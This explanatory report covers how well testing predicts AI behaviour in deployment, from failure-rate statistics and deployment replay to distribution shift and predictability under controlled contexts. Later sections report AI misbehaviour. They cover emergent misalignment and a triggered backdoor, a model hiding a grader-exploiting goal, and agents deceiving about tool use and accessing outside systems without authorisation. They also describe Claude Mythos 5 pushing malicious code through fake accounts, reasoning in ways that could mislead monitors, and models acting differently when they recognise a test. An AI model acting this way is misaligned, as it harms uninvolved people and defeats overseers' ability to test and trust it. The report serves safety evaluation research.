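All of these calculations assume that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases in use. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (quoted in Jones, 2025), Strigini describes the RAND argument as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". For a car, the way it is used includes the roads and the pattern of driving. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a measurement from one site to forecast reliability at the other.

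Whether a test covers the kinds of questions people will ask can matter more than the size of the test. Suppose that 1% of a hospital's questions to a chatbot are of a kind that the test left out, such as questions about newborns. The chatbot might fail on all of them, so the hospital can't rule out an overall failure rate of 1%, whether the developer tested ten thousand other questions or ten billion.

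Many safety tests deliberately use unrepresentative prompts, chosen because they are especially likely to cause trouble. This is a good way to find faults, but if a model fails on 10% of such prompts, nobody can tell from this figure alone how often it will fail for ordinary users.

### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three counts each test only as a pass or a failure. A language model that samples its tokens has some probability of failing on each prompt, so it may fail a prompt that it passed once.

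In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

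*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting failures that have not yet occurred in testing. It uses each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled answer to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than whether a single answer passed or failed. A large deployment will include prompts with higher elicitation probabilities than any in the test, and the method estimates how high they will be.

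The researchers measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Let s be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives reasons to expect that ln(1/n) is approximately a straight-line function of s among the highest scores. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

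Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by a third each time prompts become ten times rarer. One prompt in 10,000 should then exceed about 10^-2.7, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should exceed about 10^-1.8, or 1.7%. A tester could thus use 1,000 prompts to predict the existence of a prompt that fails about once in 60 tries, even though none of the 1,000 fails that often.

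Jones and colleagues tested this on questions that a language model had written about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 questions were used to forecast 90,000. The average error across all settings was equivalent to a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were much further off. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

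Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without sampling any answers. However, a real answer could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time.

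The method extends the rule of three a long way, but it still assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same generator and did not study distribution shift. They note that real attackers may adjust their questions to the model's answers. Their largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many questions as the test, while a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many.

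Measuring small elicitation probabilities normally takes many samples, and Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with a technique called importance sampling. They make harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, sample from this altered model, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would show no failures 95% of the time.

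This method works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original, and it requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Even a precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor forecast of behaviour in deployment, where thousands of people word the same request differently.

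### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer that already runs a popular chatbot can build realistic tests from its users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in use. After release, they check the forecast by grading real conversations with the model in the same way.

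This comparison is unusually direct evidence of how well testing forecasts behaviour in use. It covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. For the newest, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the results. However, they had improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, so these were not entirely pre-release forecasts.

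The replay was good at predicting whether misbehaviour would increase or decrease. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. The replay's one mistake was to predict that sexual content would fall with GPT-5.2, when it rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

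The forecasts were less accurate about the size of a change. With GPT-5.4, hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39 per 100,000 replies, compared with a forecast of 25.1. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The observed rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software around the model. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had reproduced that software perfectly.

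The replay was also no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, although it came closer to the true rate in 11 of the 20 categories. Many rates had barely changed, and for those the simple assumption was hard to improve on. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was more accurate in 8. Developers therefore learn most from a replay when a new model differs from the old one, provided that people still use it in much the same way.

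Replaying old conversations still can't reliably detect rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a replay of one million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, much as in importance sampling. They add that even this would miss dangers from new abilities that the old conversations give the model no occasion to use.

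Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their later steps depend on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding work. A model used to tell real records from simulated ones initially mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original records, the code as it stood at the time and other aids, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

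Outsiders without access to private conversations can replay public ones instead. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. A hospital or regulator could therefore make a rough forecast for chatbots without a developer's data, although nobody has shown that this works for agents.

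### Predicting which tasks will fail

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses six imaginary cars to illustrate that a user cannot tell from an average failure rate whether a system will fail on the task at hand. Researchers can look for patterns in a real system's failures by training a second model, sometimes called an assessor, on records of the tasks the system attempted and the results. The assessor learns to estimate the probability that the system will succeed on a new task.

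An assessor can be used to apply a rejection rule, which lets the system attempt a task only if its estimated probability of success is high enough. Suppose a system would succeed on 800 of 1,000 tasks, and the rule rejects 300 tasks, including 180 of the 200 that the system would have failed. The system then attempts 700 tasks and fails on 20, so its success rate rises from 80% to 97%. But people must now do 120 tasks that the system would have done correctly.

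The rule depends on how well the estimates separate successes from failures, a property called discrimination. If 800 of 1,000 tasks succeed, an assessor that gives every task an 80% chance is well calibrated but does not help in choosing which to reject. A common measure of discrimination is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher estimate, which would be about 50% for random guessing.

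Developers can also ask the system how confident it is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues did this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), using agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents handled simulated customer service in τ-bench and answered questions in GAIA that require browsing the web and handling files. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A rejection rule based on an agent's own confidence would therefore work less well on the more open-ended tasks.

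The agents also gave their ratings only after finishing. A rating at that point can stop a person from relying on a wrong answer, but it comes too late to prevent a mistaken refund or file deletion. An assessor that judges the task in advance avoids this problem, but it needs examples of failure to learn from. If a system fails once in a million tasks, a million records would contain about one failure. Assessors are therefore better suited to common failures than to rare disasters, and like every other test, they rely on new tasks resembling the old ones.

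### Repeating the same task

An AI agent's result on one attempt at a task often fails to predict its result on the next attempt at the same task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software. An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

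In another experiment, three agents attempted each task three times. The last column below shows how often each agent would have succeeded in all three runs if every task had been equally hard for it and the runs had been independent.

| Agent's model | Success in one run | Success in all three runs | Expected if all tasks were equally difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
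| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

The agents were much more consistent than the figures in the last column, so most of the variation was between tasks. Running each task several times can therefore help identify the tasks on which an agent is dependable, which a single run of each cannot do.

Other tests from 2026 found similar inconsistency. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across 50 tasks, results varied between repeats on 18% for an agent running on GPT-Sol and 46% for one running on Sonnet. On a larger set of 87 tasks, an agent given five attempts at each passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Rabanser and colleagues, who also ran each task five times, found low consistency in all 15 models and only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger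 ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

Averages are much steadier than individual results. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran Sonnet 5.5 three times on 26 engineering design tasks and estimated its average score, with 95% confidence, at between 0.305 and 0.326. That interval describes the uncertainty of the average for these tasks, not the likely score of a new run, let alone the quality of the next design. A firm might plan with the average if it orders thousands of designs, but not if it needs a single bridge.

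Turning off random sampling does not make agents fully consistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made three smaller agents always choose their most likely token, and all three still gave different results on some repeats. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two agents, from 12.5% to 18% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. Small differences in an agent's surroundings can be enough to change its results. Cosmetic changes to the desktop reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every time from 61.2% to 55.7%.

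Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some of the unpredictability had therefore come from ambiguous requests, which people who deploy agents can clarify without changing the model.

### Which forecasts testing can supply

Of the four kinds of forecast (the exact action, the frequency, a bound and the outcome), testing is best at forecasting the frequency. If the cases are representative, a test of n trials can detect failure rates down to roughly 3/n. Extrapolating from such a test can estimate rates perhaps a hundred or a thousand times lower, with errors that often stay within a factor of ten but are sometimes much larger.

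Testing can rarely predict exactly what an agent will do. Rabanser and colleagues found that even when agents repeat a task, the agents tend to choose similar kinds of action but carry them out in a different order.

Testing also cannot prove that a system will never fail in a particular way, unless the tests cover every possible input. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on how often a failure occurs, but it does not rule the failure out or limit how bad it could be. Those guarantees have to come from a proof or from limits on what the system can control.

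If an agent has completed a task a large number of times under the same conditions, people have good reason to expect it to succeed again. Ten successes in ten attempts are too few, because they are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

A failure frequency estimated from tests becomes less useful as the scale of use grows. A clinic that will consult a system 1,000 times a year could test it on 3,000 representative cases. If it found no failures, it could be 95% confident that the system would fail no more than about once a year on average. For a chatbot with 100 million uses a day, the same assurance would take about 110 billion test cases.

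## Why behaviour in tests may not carry over to deployment

A clinic that tests an AI system on 3,000 cases and finds no failures can rely on that result only if its own patients resemble those in the test. Each kind of case must be about as common in the clinic as in the test, and the system must be about as likely to fail on it in both. Distribution shift, in which use differs from training or testing, can break either condition.

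Some shifts change only how common each kind of case is. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 1% of questions about adults and 10% of questions about children. If 5% of the test questions are about children, the failure rate in the test is 1.45%. In a children's hospital, where 90% of the questions are about children, it is 9.1%. The hospital can calculate the second figure in advance by weighting the failure rates for adults and children by its own mix of questions.

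The calculation needs test questions about children, and it gives the wrong result if the failure rates themselves change. This could happen if new guidelines lower the recommended dose of a drug, so that an answer the testers counted as correct is now a mistake. Users can also cause a shift, since nurses who have come to trust a chatbot with simple questions may start asking it harder ones.

The damage a shift does depends on what the system has learned. One image classifier may recognise a tumour by its shape, while another relies on a mark that a particular scanner leaves on its images. If all the test images come from that scanner, both classifiers can get the same score, and the difference between them appears only when the hospital buys a new scanner.

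### Equally accurate models that behave differently

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2020 paper by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google, calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere.

For example, in a simple model of an epidemic, the number of infected people at first grows at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day and a recovery rate of 0.1 therefore give the same early growth as rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and both pairs fit the first weeks of data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and only about 6% with the second.

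A neural network has far more adjustable numbers than an epidemic model, and its training involves random choices. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in those random choices. All 50 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. Networks that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina showed a similar pattern when the researchers tested them on photographs from a type of camera not used for the training data.

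Developers can train several models and keep one that also passes stress tests, which imitate particular shifts. This helps only with shifts that somebody has thought of, and training a very large language model several times to compare the results would be extremely expensive.

### Two world models behind the same choices

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) formally analyses what an observer can predict about an AI system's decisions in one environment after watching it make decisions in another. The analysis assumes that the system acts as if it had a world model, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what, and that it always makes the decision that is best according to this model.

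In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Patients fall into five equally common types, and nobody can tell which type a patient is. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. The table shows two world models, A and B, that the AI might have.

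| Patient type | Blood pressure without the second drug | What works without it (both models) | What works with it (model A) | What works with it (model B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | Unhealthy | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | Unhealthy | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | Healthy | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Unhealthy | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

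Without the second drug, both models imply that treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1 whichever model it has. With the second drug, the expected benefit under model A is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0, so the AI still chooses treatment 1. Under model B it is 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0, so the AI chooses treatment 0. The two models fit every observation of patients without the second drug equally well, so the doctors cannot use such data, however much they have, to predict which treatment the AI will choose for patients with the second drug.

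The models differ only in their predictions for types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen those patients with healthy blood pressure. These types make up 60% of all patients. For the other 40%, the second drug changes nothing, and the data show that treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. So with the second drug, treatment 1 must work for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. Since these ranges overlap, either treatment could be better in the AI's world model.

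Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. If the AI is choosing between two treatments, the definitions are equivalent. If it is choosing among ten, weak predictability might mean ruling out only one, which would still be valuable if that treatment were the dangerous one.

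Their Theorem 1 covers shifts that fix some variable at a known value, as the second drug does. According to the theorem, an observer can rule out a decision if and only if its best possible result, given the data, is worse than the worst possible result of some other decision. This is easier when the fixed value was already common. If 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and the treatments worked as well for them as before, treatment 1 would work for at least 90% of patients taking the second drug and treatment 0 for at most 55%. The observer could then rule out the AI choosing treatment 0.

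The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The AI must be an optimising agent, and its world model must be correct about the effects of every decision in the environment where people observed it. The observer sees the AI's circumstances, decisions and results, and knows its goal, but cannot see its world model. The observer must also know what will change. If they know only that something about a variable will change, then by Theorem 3 they cannot rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data were.

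Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. In the medical example, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be as low as −0.4 (40% minus 80%). If the AI's beliefs about the observed environment can be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions), this minimum falls to −0.55. It falls to −0.64 if the AI has learned its own goal, which is known only to agree with the intended one in at least 90% of cases where the patient is healthy. If nothing is known about how the two goals are related, the minimum is −1, so the observations are useless.

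An observer can reasonably guess more than these results allow them to prove. The theorem allows for every world model that fits the data, however contrived. If training tends to produce simple world models, an observer who knew this could often make a good forecast without being certain. Data from more environments also help. Here, a small trial of the second drug would show how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to each treatment, and an AI that had learned from the trial would be predictable.

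### Narrow training with broad effects

Bellot and colleagues consider a fixed AI in a changing environment. Developers also change the AI itself, and a small amount of extra training can alter its behaviour on subjects the training didn't cover.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security flaw that the answer does not mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

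The flawed code alone does not explain the change, because training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests said it was for a computer security class. In another version, the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a trigger. That model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so testers who did not know the trigger would probably have approved it.

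Experts had not foreseen this. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Asking before publication gives better evidence than asking afterwards, when many would say they had expected the results.

### What access to a model's internals could add

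The limits in Theorem 1 apply to someone who sees only behaviour. A doctor who could read the medical AI's world model would know whether it was A or B. Developers can inspect every number in their models, but they understand only some of what the numbers represent.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared the internal activity of models before and after the kind of training that Betley and colleagues used. One pattern of activity, normally strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters, became stronger in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and the researchers could use it to predict whether a model would be misaligned. A developer who had only planned to test the model's code could therefore detect the problem by checking for this pattern. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour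 they were trying to explain, which makes the search much easier.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model whose hidden goal was to exploit known flaws in the automatic grader that developers use in training. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about the goal. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. The successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the result does not show how much access to the internals helped by itself.

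By 2026, Anthropic was using similar tools in its safety assessments to look for signs that a model treats its situation as a test. Whether a model had done so became a central question in the investigation of an incident that July.

### The July 2026 incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, which required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran the test. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and ran them without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

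UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", and AISI admitted that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

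AISI had not anticipated anything so severe, according to Scientific American. Yet the behaviour was common under these particular conditions, with Mythos 5 going out of scope in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. If that is the true rate, ten runs have a 90% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. It was a surprise because nobody had predicted what the model would do under these conditions, not because the behaviour was rare.

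The model called the people it targeted "personas" in its reasoning, as if they were characters in the exercise. This could have been an honest mistake about where the test ended. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August, AISI's researchers still did not know when the model had understood that its actions were real.

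Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar confusion in the company's own tests, where Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, which gave Claude a reason to think that nothing was real. The testers were themselves wrong about the context, because a misconfiguration had left Claude connected. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

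### What the model said and what it did

AISI tested the honest-mistake explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). A model can process only a limited amount of text, so on a long task the agent's software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real.

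The model continued its task from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses of the websites and tools. Separately, the model was given the same summary and asked directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four pieces of it, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harmful. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, meaning that it carried out, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer. This suggests that the model didn't attack because it mistook the maintainer for a character, since correcting that mistake should have stopped it.

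An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such instructions would normally come from the user or the developer rather than from a summary, and the model might follow them more reliably in that case.

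Other models showed the same gap. Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

A developer who tested Mythos 5 only by asking it questions would therefore have forecast the wrong behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training, meant to make it act as intended, may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This would be a distribution shift within a single model's work, from short conversations to long assignments. They don't have enough information about the model's training to confirm this explanation.

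When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave arguments that did not support its answer. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model sometimes argued that a legitimate exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. The model also took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

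Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the model always reached the conclusion that let it carry on with its task, whereas random errors would sometimes have favoured stopping. A general lack of ability doesn't explain the errors either, since less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them. Part of the evidence is the model's written reasoning, which the researchers acknowledge may not reflect how the model actually reached its conclusions.

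This kind of reasoning can also mislead the people or programs that monitor an agent. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's automatic monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

### Equal scores for different reasons

AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off, and ran eight models on each challenge several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

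| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
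| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their reasons for holding back support different forecasts. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack where the obstacles are smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack was out of scope or harmful, which would still be true in an easier setting. This is another case of underspecification, but here the models' reasoning gives some indication of how their behaviour would diverge. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs.

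### Models that recognise a test

Opus 5.5 may also have scored as it did because it recognised the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can make a test nearly useless for predicting behaviour in deployment. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The testers will observe misbehaviour in 1% of cases, a tenth of the rate in deployment. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure that 1% more precisely.

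Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not control what the model stated. The scenarios that seemed more like tests may have been ones where the model would have behaved well anyway.

AISI's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Mythos 5 attacked most often but mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models attacked far less and raised the possibility much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute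 it to training. Both could have contributed, and counting attacks in tests that the models can recognise doesn't show how much each did.

A model can also notice that its surroundings are simulated without concluding that anyone is testing its alignment. A test could then overestimate misbehaviour, because the model may act more freely when it treats the victims as fictional. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models. Nobody knows how much of Astra's higher attack rate would carry over to a setting that it took to be real.

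Misbehaviour in a test still matters when the model believes the test is a simulation, because the model may also mistake real work for a simulation and behave the same way. Mythos 5 treated a real person as simulated, and OpenAI has found signs of the same confusion in 0.76% of its models' internal work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

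A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and access to its internals helps to detect this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures may be too low, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

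As cheema objects, the 43% measures how often awareness influenced a choice, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Researchers can measure the effect by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and rerunning the tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. A hospital or regulator would need to know the size of that increase to correct a test result before relying on it.

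## How control over the context changes predictability

People can deal with distribution shift by making the tests more like real use or by keeping real use within the conditions of the tests. The second approach relies on the claim that an AI system is much more predictable in a context that people fully control than in one they only partly know.

The claim is plausible because fixing some features of a system's surroundings greatly reduces the number of combinations to check. A computer that checks a million combinations per second would need decades to check every combination of fifty yes-or-no features. If the people deploying the system can fix thirty of those features, about a million combinations remain, and the same computer can check them in about a second.

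Control over the context helps with some forecasts more than others. On a chessboard, it guarantees limits on what a strong engine can do but doesn't reveal the engine's next move. Control also makes it easier to measure how often a behavior occurs. If a language model receives the same prompt every day, its developer can sample ten thousand replies in advance and count the bad ones.

### The parts of a context

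*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) divides an AI system's context into five parts: other software, hardware such as scanners, the physical surroundings, the people who interact with the system, and the social and political situation. The social situation is easy to overlook. A hospital might test a diagnostic system as a second opinion and then, when it runs short of radiologists, let the system give the only opinion. The software and the scans would be the same, but no radiologist would be there to catch the system's mistakes.

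To decide what to restrict, people need to separate what they can control from what they can't. The table does this for three kinds of system.

| Part of the context | Robotaxi | Autonomous weapon | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Roads, traffic and weather | A battlefield | Any text, file or web page |
| Users | Passengers, who choose a destination | Trained soldiers | Anyone |
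| Tools and permitted effects | Driving | Force against certain targets | Whatever the user connects |
| Place | A mapped service area | An area that a commander chooses | Often the open internet |
| Duration | One trip | Minutes to days | Minutes to days |
| Adversaries | Occasional vandals | The enemy | Fraudsters and hackers |

Limiting a system's inputs makes testing more complete. A form with five menus of ten options each has 100,000 possible inputs, and a hospital could test them all. If it replaces the form with a text box, it can test only a tiny sample of the possible inputs.

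Limits on what a system can do work even if nobody can predict its behavior. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds of at most $50, and separate software stops it after 200 refunds a day. The shop can't lose more than $10,000 a day in refunds, whatever the model does. But such limits have to cover combinations of tools. An agent that can both read private files and send emails could email the files to a stranger, which it couldn't do with either tool alone.

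A system's past failure rate is a poor guide to its future failure rate when adversaries can choose the inputs. If a system fails on one input in a million, ordinary users will rarely come across that input, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

### Harm inside and outside the intended conditions

The probability that one use of a system causes harm depends on how often people use it outside the intended conditions:

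P(harm) = P(inside) × P(harm | inside) + P(outside) × P(harm | outside)

Here P(harm | inside) and P(harm | outside) are the probabilities of harm when the system is within the intended conditions and when it is not. Suppose these are one in 100,000 (10^-5) and one in 100 (10^-2), and 1% of use is outside those conditions. The total probability of harm is 0.99 × 10^-5 + 0.01 × 10^-2, or about 1.1 × 10^-4, and the 1% of use outside the intended conditions causes about 91% of it.

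With these invented figures, halving the failure rate inside would reduce the total by less than 5%, while halving the share of use that strays outside would reduce it by 45%. Developers can also make use outside less dangerous, for example by having a car stop when it no longer recognises the road. If that cut the failure rate outside to one in 1,000, the total would fall to about 2 × 10^-5, less than a fifth of the original.

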